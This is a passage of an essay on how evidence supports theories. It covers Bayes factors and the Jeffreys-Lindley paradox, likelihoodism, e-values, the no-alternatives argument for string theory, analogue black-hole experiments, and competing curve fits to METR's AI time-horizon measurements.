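The same example shows how hard it is to add up evidence for a theory. The weight of two results together always equals the weight of the first plus the weight of the second *given* the first. Adding their separate weights is safe only if the results are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Good reports that such independence usually requires "true" and "false" each to specify a single set of probabilities for the outcomes, which "fair" and "loaded" do for his die but "general relativity is false" does not.

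Suppose a second expedition, with different instruments and independent errors, gets the same result as the first. If the unknown theories rule out the bending, the first result has already eliminated them, so the second only compares general relativity with Newton's theory and adds 19.5 decibans. If the unknown theories predict the bending, the first result has made them the main rivals, with about 91% of the probability that remains for "general relativity is false". They also predicted the second result, so it adds only 0.4 decibans. Doubling the first score would therefore be nearly right if the unknown theories rule out the bending, but almost 10 decibans too high if they predict it.

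### Priors inside a hypothesis

Even when the rival hypothesis is stated exactly, it may contain an unknown quantity. Suppose a scientist wants to know whether a true mean is zero. The scientist takes 100 measurements that vary around the unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1, and their average is 0.25. The average has a standard error of 0.1, so it lies 2.5 standard errors from zero (z = 2.5). If the true mean is zero, the probability of an average at least this far from zero, called the p-value, is 0.012.

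A Bayes factor compares "the mean is zero" with "the mean is something else". The second hypothesis predicts nothing until the scientist says which other means are plausible. A common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ (tau). The Bayes factor in favour of zero is then

√(1 + nτ²) × exp[−z²nτ² / 2(1 + nτ²)]

where n is the number of measurements. The result for these data depends heavily on τ:

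| Prior standard deviation (τ) | Bayes factor | Decibans against zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.5 to 1 against zero | 7.4 |
| 1 | 2.2 to 1 against zero | 3.4 |
| 10 | 4.4 to 1 for zero | −6.4 |
| 100 | 44 to 1 for zero | −16.4 |

With τ = 10, the second hypothesis spreads its probability over means from about −20 to 20. Nearly all of these means would make an average of 0.25 almost impossible, so the hypothesis as a whole predicts the data badly. The hypothesis that the mean is zero also predicts the data badly, but not as badly as the second hypothesis does.

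The choice between τ = 1 and τ = 10 affects whether zero is the better hypothesis, but it barely affects the best estimate of the mean if the mean isn't zero, which is 0.25 to two decimal places either way. The two Bayes factors stay about 10 decibans apart however many measurements there are, but more data can make that gap unimportant. If the mean really is 0.25, a few hundred more measurements will produce strong evidence against zero with either prior.

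The conflict between p-values and Bayes factors became famous after Dennis Lindley described it in 1957. If z stays the same while n grows, the p-value does not change, but the Bayes factor increasingly favours a mean of zero. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) gives an example with 16,818 measurements, z = 1.96 and τ = 1. A statistician who uses the usual 5% cut-off for p-values rejects a mean of zero, while a Bayesian who began with even odds is 95% sure that the mean is zero.

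Robert doesn't think this is really a paradox. If the mean is not zero, z grows without limit as the data accumulate instead of staying the same, and both methods end up rejecting zero. He also defends the Bayes factor's behaviour when τ is very large, arguing that someone with no idea what the alternative is should not choose it. Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, go further and call any philosophical argument about the matter irrelevant. The mathematics is not in dispute, but a scientist can't use it to decide which τ to use.

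#### Conventional priors and ranges

One response is to agree on a standard prior. Kass and Raftery explain that the BIC score corresponds approximately to a prior with as much information as one observation. Here that means τ = 1, and BIC gives 2.3 to 1 against zero, close to the exact 2.2. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) proposes priors that express complete indifference to the sample size, which remove the Bayes factor's dependence on it. Conventions like these make users agree, but so would a shared guess, and a scientist who knows something about the likely size of the mean has good reason to use a different prior.

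Reporting the Bayes factor for a range of priors is usually more informative. In this example, no normal prior centred on zero gives more than 5.5 to 1 against zero, so even the most favourable choice of τ makes the evidence much weaker than a p-value of 0.012 might suggest. But a large enough τ can make the Bayes factor favour zero by any amount, so the scientist has to use knowledge of the subject to limit the range. If the measurements are changes in patients' blood pressure, τ = 10 implies that the treatment's average effect is probably several times as large as the differences between patients, which few doctors would believe. With τ between 0.1 and 1, the evidence is between 2.2 and 5.5 to 1 against zero. That is only 3 to 7 decibans, but everyone who accepts the range can agree that the data count against zero.

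### Comparing only named rivals

Likelihoodists avoid both the catch-all hypothesis and priors by comparing only hypotheses that give the data a definite probability. Richard Royall, whose 1997 book is the standard defence of this view, held that evidence is always evidence for one hypothesis *over another*, and that the likelihood ratio measures its strength. On this view, the eclipse result favours Einstein over Newton by 90 to 1, or 19.5 decibans, and physicists can agree on this whatever they think about theories nobody has invented.

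In the example with 100 measurements, the data favour a mean of 0.25 over a mean of zero by 23 to 1. They do not distinguish zero from 0.5, since the observed average lies exactly halfway between them, and they favour zero over a mean of 1 by about 70 billion to 1. These figures are correct, but the scientist asked whether the mean is zero, and likelihoodism gives no single figure that answers this. Always comparing zero with the best-fitting rival would give a single figure, but it could never favour zero, because the best-fitting mean is always the observed average.

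A rival invented to fit the data causes a similar problem. If someone shuffles a deck and turns over the ace of spades, the evidence favours "all 52 cards are aces of spades" over "this is an ordinary deck" by 52 to 1. Royall answered that we should distinguish what the evidence shows from what we should believe. The trick-deck hypothesis gains 17 decibans but remains improbable because it was so improbable to begin with. This seems right, but deciding what to believe then still requires a prior.

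Steel (2007), in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, separates two claims that people often conflate as the "likelihood principle". The first is that two sets of data give each hypothesis the same support if the probabilities the hypotheses assign to one set are proportional to those they assign to the other. For instance, 50 heads in 100 tosses should give each hypothesis about the coin the same support whether the experimenter planned to stop after 100 tosses or after 50 heads. The second is that two hypotheses receive equal support from the same data if they make the data equally probable. Steel argues that Bayesians have a compelling reason to accept the first claim but no comparable reason to accept or reject the second. Someone can therefore agree with likelihoodists about what matters in the data without agreeing that support consists only of comparisons between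 two specified hypotheses.

### Evidence as winnings in a bet

A newer proposal measures the evidence against a hypothesis by how much money someone could have made by betting against it. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) defines an e-value as a quantity calculated from the data that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It represents what the bettor gets back for each dollar staked. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor should not expect to make a profit, so large winnings are evidence that it is false.

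A bettor can test the hypothesis that Good's die is fair by betting against it. For each dollar staked, the bettor gets back $2 if the die lands on six and 80 cents otherwise. If the die is fair, the average return is 1/6 × $2 + 5/6 × $0.80, which is $1. The payoffs are the likelihood ratios for "loaded" against "fair", and Turing noticed in the 1940s that the average likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is 1. A bettor who starts with $1, reinvests everything and sees six sixes in ten throws ends up with 2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about $26. If the die is fair, the chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game continues.

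That guarantee still holds if researchers decide during a study whether to collect more data. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial with 50 patients that gives a promising but inconclusive p-value of 0.1, after which the researchers' boss pays for 30 more patients. The researchers can't simply calculate a new p-value from all 80, because they might have stopped at 50 if the first result had been different. With e-values, they can multiply the e-values from the two batches. E-values can also be combined when nobody knows how the studies are related. If two studies give e-values of 20 and 10, the average, 15, is still a valid e-value. It is much lower than their product, 200, but it doesn't overstate the evidence.

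The bettor doesn't need a catch-all hypothesis either. To test whether a string of digits is random, the bettor can compress it with a program such as zip. Each bit saved doubles the e-value, so saving 10 bits gives an e-value of about 1,000, or 30 decibans against randomness. Researchers have found that zip can substantially compress the output of standard random number generators. The bettor can use this test without believing that zip describes how the generators work, or specifying how probable the output would be if it were not random.

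This solves only some of the problems of agreement. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that there are usually many e-values for the same hypothesis, and that different analysts may bet differently. In the example with 100 measurements, the Bayes factors against zero are e-values. Someone who bet according to τ = 1 turned a dollar into $2.20, and someone who bet according to τ = 10 was left with 23 cents. Treated as an e-value, the second figure need not count as evidence for zero, because a low e-value generally shows only that a bet failed, and it may have been a bad bet. Analysts can also settle on a bet before they see the data, which is easier than settling on what to believe.

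The drawback is that an e-value normally measures evidence *against* a hypothesis. If all ravens are black, each observed raven has a probability of 1 of being black, so no fair bet against this law can make money from a black raven. Someone who starts with a dollar and bets against the law will have at most a dollar after a million black ravens. The same ravens would make a fortune for someone betting against "half of all ravens are black", but no bet's winnings measure support for the law itself. In this respect e-values are close to Popper's view that tests can count against a theory but cannot make it probable.

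### Does one calculus fit all evidence?

John Norton objects to the assumption behind all these scales, that the rules of probability apply everywhere. He holds that every good inductive inference is justified by facts about its particular subject, and he thinks the rules of probability can misrepresent the evidence where no such facts support them.

Norton's simplest case is complete ignorance, where we have no evidence about whether something is red, blue or some other colour. He argues that we then have no more support for "red or blue" than for "red". But the probability of "red or blue" is the sum of the probabilities of "red" and "blue", so it must be higher than that of "red" unless "blue" has probability zero. Probability also has no value that means "no evidence either way", because a low probability for "red" requires a high one for "not red".

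He also imagines a machine that picks a whole number without favouring any. If it favours none, relabelling the numbers should not change the chances. We could relabel the numbers so that the evens became the multiples of 4, since both sets are infinite and both leave out infinitely many numbers. The machine should therefore have the same chance, p, of picking an even number as of picking a multiple of 4. By the same reasoning, p is also the chance of picking an even number that is not a multiple of 4. These two sets together make up the evens, so p = p + p, and p must be zero. But the odd numbers have the same chance as the evens, so the chance of picking either an even or an odd number would be zero instead of 1.

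Bayesians can reply that Norton's requirements for ignorance and fairness are too strong. If they give up countable additivity and the demand that every relabelling preserve the chances, they can give the even numbers a probability of 1/2, the multiples of 4 a probability of 1/4 and each single number a probability of zero. Norton can answer that nothing about the machine justifies treating the usual order of the numbers as special.

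Many Bayesians represent ignorance with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Good considered such ranges more fundamental than exact values, which he used mainly for simplicity. The whole range between 0 and 1 could then represent having no evidence either way. However, someone who starts with that range cannot learn from evidence that falls short of proof. On the log-odds scale, the range runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so adding 20 decibans to every value leaves it unchanged. To learn from such evidence, they have to start with a narrower range, and Norton would ask what facts justify it.

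A more general Bayesian reply is that people have to act on their beliefs. Anyone whose betting odds break the rules of probability can be led to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This is a strong reason to use probabilities when making decisions, even about theories, but a weaker reason to think they measure how strongly the evidence supports a theory. After all, two people can both avoid such losses while one starts at −10 decibans and the other at −60.

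## How a theory can gain support before it can be tested

String theory treats elementary particles as tiny vibrating strings, and many physicists consider it the most promising attempt to describe gravity and quantum phenomena together. They do not expect to test its characteristic predictions in the foreseeable future, and decades of work have not produced a complete version of the theory. Even so, many string theorists in the 1990s were highly confident in it. The philosopher Richard Dawid argues in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence* that such a theory can still become probable, partly because physicists have long searched for a viable alternative and found none. Other researchers hope to learn about black hole radiation, which is too faint to detect, by experimenting on fluids that obey equations of the same form.

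### The no-alternatives argument

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, consider scientists who have looked long and hard for an alternative to a theory H without finding one. H itself implies nothing about how many theories people will think of, so their failure cannot support H in the way a successful prediction would. The argument links the two through the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If there are few, a failed search is less surprising, and the scientists are also more likely to have hit on the right theory. The argument uses four variables:

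- **T**: H is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- **F**: scientists have not found an alternative, despite considerable effort.
- **Y**: the number of alternatives that meet the theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make distinguishable predictions about future experiments.
- **D**: how difficult it is to find an alternative, given the scientists' abilities and resources.

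Dawid and colleagues make five assumptions about them:

1. For anyone who already knew how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one would be no further evidence about T.
2. D is independent of Y.
3. More alternatives never make failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make H more likely to be adequate.
5. There are at least two possible values of Y for which the smaller number makes both failure and the adequacy of H strictly more likely.

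F supports T if P(T and F) is greater than P(T) × P(F). Let yₖ be the probability that there are k alternatives, tₖ the probability of T if there are k, and fₖ the probability of F if there are k, averaged over the levels of difficulty. The first two assumptions make P(T and F) the sum of yₖtₖfₖ over all values of k. Subtracting P(T) × P(F) and grouping the terms in pairs gives

P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = sum over all pairs i < k of yᵢyₖ(tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ)

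Assumptions 3 and 4 ensure that neither bracket is ever negative, and assumption 5 ensures that both are positive for at least one pair. The total is therefore above zero, which means the failed search supports H.

The result also holds for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain of it. It therefore depends on what counts as an alternative. Infinitely many curves pass through any three points, but Dawid and colleagues do not count theories as different if they differ only in the value of a parameter. "All ravens are blite" is harder to exclude, since it makes different predictions from "all ravens are black". The theoretical constraints would have to rule it out, and Dawid and colleagues leave it to scientists to decide what counts as a genuine alternative. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects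 that the proof begs the question against empiricists, because it cannot convince anyone who does not already accept this kind of support.

### When the search fails because the problem is hard

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory H has either no alternatives (probability 0.2) or nine (probability 0.8). H is certain to be adequate if it has no alternatives, and has a 1 in 10 chance of being adequate if it has nine. The probability of T, the claim that H is adequate, is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28. Suppose also that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If nine alternatives exist, scientists miss them all 10% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard, which averages 50%. If no alternatives exist, scientists are certain to find none.

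The search fails. The probability of this was 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, so the probability that there are no alternatives rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. The probability of T rises to 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1, which is 0.40. But the probability that the problem is hard rises too, from 0.50 to 0.77. By any of the four main measures of support, the failure supports "this problem is hard" more strongly than it supports the theory. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen and that it weakens the argument. How much the failure is worth depends on what we already know about the problem:

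| | Probability of T before the search | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard equally likely | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Known to be easy | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Known to be hard | 0.28 | 0.30 |

String theory looks like a case of the last kind. Theories of quantum gravity are so difficult that physicists have not completed even the leading one, so it would not be surprising if they had missed others. The amount of effort matters too, and the groups working on other approaches are smaller. These approaches start from the basic principles of quantum mechanics rather than from the theories of present-day particle physics. They count as alternatives if the only requirement is a quantum theory of gravity. Physicists who also require the theory to grow out of particle physics may exclude them, but then their list of alternatives is shorter because they chose stricter constraints.

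*No alternative to proliferation* (2017), a critique from within quantum gravity research, accepts that scientists often reason this way but calls Dawid's application to string theory "extremely generous and not really solid". It adds that cautious scientists usually claim only that a theory is the best available. That weaker claim gives the theory less support, because the best available theory may still be a poor one.

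### Fluids that stand in for black holes

In 1975 Stephen Hawking published a calculation implying that black holes emit faint thermal radiation. The heavier the black hole, the colder the radiation. Radiation from detectable black holes would be millions of times colder than the microwave background that fills the universe, so astronomers have no realistic prospect of observing it.

William Unruh proposed in 1981 that physicists could study a similar effect in fluids. If water drains from a bathtub fast enough, it moves faster than sound beyond a certain point, and no sound made past that point can travel back up. Physicists call this a "dumb hole", meaning a mute one. The equation for sound waves in a suitable flow has the same form as the equation for a field near a black hole, so the same calculation predicts that the fluid will emit a thermal stream of phonons, the quantum units of sound.

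Several teams have since found the classical part of this effect in water tanks. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the quantum part in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms share a single quantum state. He measured the entanglement between pairs of phonons on opposite sides of the horizon, rather than the radiation itself. Nobody can make this measurement on a real black hole, because nobody can observe the inside. Steinhauer spoke of "experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction", but the physicist Daniel Harlow said that such experiments "won't teach us anything about black holes".

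Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, partly agree with Harlow, accepting that matching equations are not enough. The equations for the fluid and the black hole rest on different assumptions. If those assumptions are unrelated, a result about the fluid does not change the probability of Hawking radiation.

However, the two calculations share a weakness. Hawking's calculation traces the radiation back to waves near the horizon that are shorter than the Planck length, where physicists expect their current theories to fail. The fluid calculation uses sound waves shorter than the distance between molecules, and no such waves exist. Both predictions therefore assume that whatever happens at these tiny scales makes no significant difference to the radiation. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold showed in 2005 that this is true under certain conditions,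 which gives some reason to believe the assumption but does not prove it. If radiation appears in a fluid, the assumption becomes more probable, which makes Hawking's prediction more probable too.

### How much support passes across

Let X be the shared assumption, M the claim that Hawking's framework describes black holes adequately, and E the observation of radiation in the fluid. X has a probability of x. Dardashti and colleagues treat M and E as connected only through X, and derive

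P(M|E) − P(M) = x(1 − x) × [P(E|X) − P(E|not-X)] × [P(M|X) − P(M|not-X)] / P(E)

If X is certainly true or certainly false, x(1 − x) is zero and the fluid experiment doesn't support the theory about the black hole, because it can't change our confidence in X.

For example, again with invented numbers, let x be 0.6, and suppose that M has a probability of 0.8 if X is true and 0.2 if X is false, so that P(M) is 0.56. The radiation has a 0.9 chance of appearing in the fluid if X is true and a 0.3 chance if X is false. One successful experiment then raises P(M) to 0.69. A second success, in a different medium with the same probabilities, raises it to 0.76, and a third to 0.79. Further successes cannot raise P(M) above 0.80, its value if X is certain, because the experiments test only X.

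Karim Thébault suggested, based on an early version of this analysis, that results from many media might eventually be conclusive. In the later version, Thébault and his co-authors conclude that such results will not be conclusive under plausible priors. They also show that, if X is already more probable than not, physicists can learn more about black holes from a less well understood medium, such as superfluid helium-3, than from a condensate whose behaviour they could confidently predict.

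### Does the argument assume what it sets out to show?

Dardashti, Thébault and Eric Winsberg first defended analogue experiments with an argument that did not use probabilities and included the premise that Hawking's framework is adequate for black holes. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, object that this premise begs the question, because Hawking radiation follows from the framework. They distinguish the claim that anything the framework describes will radiate from the claim that actual black holes radiate, and argue that experiments on fluids can support only the first. Physicists wanted to observe Hawking radiation partly to find out whether the framework applies to the real world, and the framework's only other specific test depends on the disputed theory of cosmic inflation.

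The Bayesian version assumes only that the framework might be adequate and that X makes this more probable. Crowther and colleagues concede that this is a weaker assumption, but they think the dispute is about whether X is connected to real black holes in the first place. They compare this dispute to the question of whether the population of China, taken as a whole, is conscious. A functionalist gives a probability of 0.75 to the view that anything with the right functional organisation is conscious, and a dualist gives it 0.01. By the same reasoning, every conscious human they observe should make both of them more confident that the population of China is conscious too, but the dualist will reply that observing humans doesn't help answer the question.

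This reply is consistent with the formula. The dualist expects humans to be conscious whether or not functional organisation is what makes them so. P(E|X) and P(E|not-X) are then equal, so the observations do not support X. The case of dumb holes is different if physicists really doubted that the radiation would appear.

Dardashti and colleagues also point out that ordinary experiments need a similar link. Researchers who studied the Earth's core by squeezing and heating iron in the laboratory had to argue that their samples behave like iron in the core. The comparison is fair up to a point, since every inference from observed to unobserved cases assumes that the two are connected. But scientists have tested theories of iron on many samples of iron, and naturalists who predict the colour of the next raven can then look at the bird. Nobody has compared a prediction based on a fluid with a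 measurement of a black hole's radiation. Crowther and colleagues seem right that the strength of the connection therefore depends on the prior, but they seem wrong that the Bayesian argument is circular, since a prior of 0.56 for M does not assume that M is true.

### When the support is more than negligible

The theorem about failed searches shows only that the support is greater than zero. *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (Menon, 2018) argues that this is too little for Dawid's purposes, because the formal argument does not guarantee a noticeable amount of support. If the probability that there are no alternatives is 0.01 instead of 0.2 in the example, the failed search raises the probability of T only from 0.11 to 0.12. *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (Dawid, 2021) replies that the priors the argument needs are plausible in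 a successful research field.

That success is the basis of what Dawid calls the meta-inductive argument. If similar theories in the same research programme have often passed their tests, there were probably few alternatives to them, and so there may be few alternatives to the new one. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) accepts that a failed search does not provide significant support on its own, but argues that it can when combined with such a record. Suppose the record raises the probability that there are no alternatives from 0.2 to 0.6. This raises the probability of T from 0.28 to 0.64, and the failed search then raises it to 0.78, so most of the increase comes from the record.

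The best example in that record is the Higgs particle. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger note that physicists had been fairly sure it existed since the mid-1980s, because they saw no other way to make particle physics consistent, and experimenters at CERN later found it. Physicists were confident in the general mechanism, not in any particular version of it. A fair record must also include cases where scientists saw no alternative and were wrong, and Kyle Stanford's history of unconceived theories contains several. So a failed search for alternatives gives substantial support only if there was already a fair chance that few existed, and if the search would probably have found one if it existed. The second condition is harder for string theory to meet.

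For analogue experiments, the most that any number of successes can add to the probability of M is (1 − x) × [P(M|X) − P(M|not-X)]. This is large only if X is in real doubt and M depends heavily on it. In the example, a physicist who thinks Hawking's framework is sound apart from the worry about tiny scales could raise the probability of M by up to 0.24 after experiments on fluids. Another physicist may doubt that the framework applies to black holes at all, and give M a probability of 0.21 if X is true and 0.20 if X is false. With the same x of 0.6, no number of fluid experiments could raise that physicist's probability of M by more than 0.004.

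## What trends in AI performance support

Many forecasts about future AI systems start from a series of measurements by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes at a 50% success rate. By November 2026, the best models had a horizon of about a working week. Several curves fit these measurements but lead to different forecasts.

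### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If nobody finishes a task, an expert usually estimates its length. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, none longer than about 30 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, passing or failing each time.

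METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the time a person needs for a task, the model's chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes.

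A model with a two-hour horizon passes two-hour tasks about half the time on average, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR uses release dates only in the next step, when it plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

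| Published | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 6.5 months |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| November 2026 | latest update | about 3.6 months |

The 2025 figure comes from the paper later published as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The January figures come from a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) introduced partly because few of the existing tasks were still too hard for the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks for the November update. The 3.6 months and the working week come from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

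The choice of doubling time greatly affects the forecast. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 7 months grows 11-fold, one that doubles every 4.3 months grows 48-fold, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100-fold.

### Rival curves through the same points

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and then levels off. The fitted curve's turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted the paper. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

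The comparison favours the sigmoid partly because of how it counts errors. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, but Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself. A curve that is 20% out on a horizon of 160 minutes misses by 32 minutes, while one that is ten times too high on a horizon of 2 seconds misses by 18 seconds. The total therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. The sigmoid also has three adjustable numbers and the exponential two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable, and say they want to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. (The version for the ICML conference has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.)

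METR rejects the sigmoid because its early part looks just like an exponential. If growth has not visibly slowed, tiny changes in the data can greatly change the fitted ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a model that separates base abilities from reasoning, the step-by-step working that OpenAI's o1 models introduced in 2024. Each component follows its own sigmoid, and the two are multiplied together. In the fitted model, base abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own in June 2026. On this account, the trend looked exponential because reasoning took off as base abilities slowed down, and it will end unless there is another breakthrough. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the levelling-off is built into the model, because any product of a fixed number of sigmoids eventually levels off, whatever the data.

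The Bayesian reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* treats the tasks like exam questions of varying difficulty and tries four shapes for the growth of ability. One gives steady exponential growth in the horizon, one accelerates (the quadratic), one can do either (the power law) and one levels off. Their scores for predicting left-out data were nearly the same. The forecasts were not, as these 95% intervals show:

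| Shape | Reaches a one-month horizon | Reaches a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | March 2028 to May 2029 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | March 2027 to October 2028 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | May 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The reanalysis also tried a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date. The data barely changed the prior probabilities for that date, so a forecast made with this curve would mostly reflect the prior.

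### What later models scored

A sigmoid like the one Ge and colleagues fitted is at half its final height at its turning point. The best horizons at that point, in mid-2025, were about two hours, so the ceiling was roughly four. Claude Opus 4.5 had already exceeded that ceiling, at about five hours. METR added the model to its chart in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the paper's data ended just before it. Claude Opus 4.6 followed eleven days after the paper, at about 12 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The working-week horizon reported in November is about ten times the sigmoid's ceiling.

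The sigmoid with a turning point in June 2025 is wrong, even allowing for measurement error. In March 2026 METR published a note on its modelling choices that applied a range of corrections to Opus 4.6, and the lowest estimate of the model's time horizon was still 5 hours 9 minutes. Growth could still level off, because anyone can refit the curve with a later turning point, much as astronomers kept Newton's theory and changed an auxiliary assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares this to official forecasts of solar power, which predicted year after year that growth would level off, while it continued.

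The model with separate base and reasoning components has not failed as clearly. Reasoning still had half of its rise ahead in June 2026, so if base abilities had almost levelled off by then, the horizon could only slightly more than double after that. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would instead quadruple by mid-January 2027.

METR's original exponential also missed, but its forecast was too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR employee, describes a forecast made at the start of 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Allowing for some acceleration, the author guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. The November figure is about 40 hours, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

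### Which observations would separate the curves

Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and takes about four months to double. Three invented curves start out this way. One levels off at 1,000 hours, one keeps doubling every four months, and in the third, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Months from now | Levels off | Steady doubling | Speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 105 hours | 113 hours | 117 hours |
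| 12 | 250 | 320 | 418 |
| 18 | 485 | 905 | 2,040 |
| 24 | 727 | 2,560 | 16,600 |

METR's confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate. After a year the highest curve is less than twice the lowest, so one measurement could not distinguish them, though after two years it probably could. Testing more models would help less than one might expect, because they all attempt the same tasks, and an unrepresentative set of tasks would shift all their results in the same direction.

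The dates in the reanalysis have the same pattern. Reaching a one-month horizon in the summer of 2027 would count against steady exponential growth, and not reaching one by the end of 2029 would favour levelling off. Reaching it between March and October 2028 would be consistent with all three growing curves.

The curves agree within the data because each was fitted to it. A bend too slight to detect there can dominate the forecast further out, as it did with the line and the quadratic through ten points. A 125-year task is about 250,000 working hours, which is 13 doublings beyond the 30-hour tasks that are the longest in the 228-task suite. The rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to 30 hours is only 9 doublings. As with the ten points, AIC and BIC can't justify a forecast so far outside the data.

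In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI tested curves in a way closer to how forecasters use them. It fitted eight curves to the models released up to a certain date, checked the predictions mainly over the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. On three of the four measures of ability it tested, including METR's horizons, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The results are decent evidence about the next six months, but they don't test any forecast beyond a year.

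### How much the analysis matters

METR's note of March 2026 followed the discovery of a mistake that had inflated recent 50% horizons by up to about a quarter. It went on to ask how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Opus 4.6, being closest to the end of the suite, was the most sensitive:

| Choice | Effect on the 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| A different success curve | up to 35% lower |
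| Only tasks that are not public | 40% lower |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | roughly 25–40% lower, very uncertain |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Which tasks happen to be in the suite | up to a factor of 2 either way |

A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results on short tasks improve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain it.

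The 80% horizons are even less certain. For one of the latest models in its data, the Bayesian reanalysis estimated an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length, but only about 5 minutes for a task picked at random, because some tasks are far harder than their length suggests. METR's own estimate was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR built another Bayesian version of the analysis and got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent models.

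These disputes have a limited effect on the forecasts. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, cutting it by 40% delays the forecast date for reaching any given horizon by about three months. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the line on the logarithmic plot moves up or down, but its slope stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that an error as large as the differences between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, an error that grows with task length could make the slope wrong. This could happen if, for instance, the people who attempted the hardest tasks were also the most skilled, and the public data can't rule that out.

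### Changing the scale

Doubling the horizon might represent a larger improvement at some points on the scale than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates were more accurate than the METR-style baseline on all 12 measures for held-out tasks, though the gains came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

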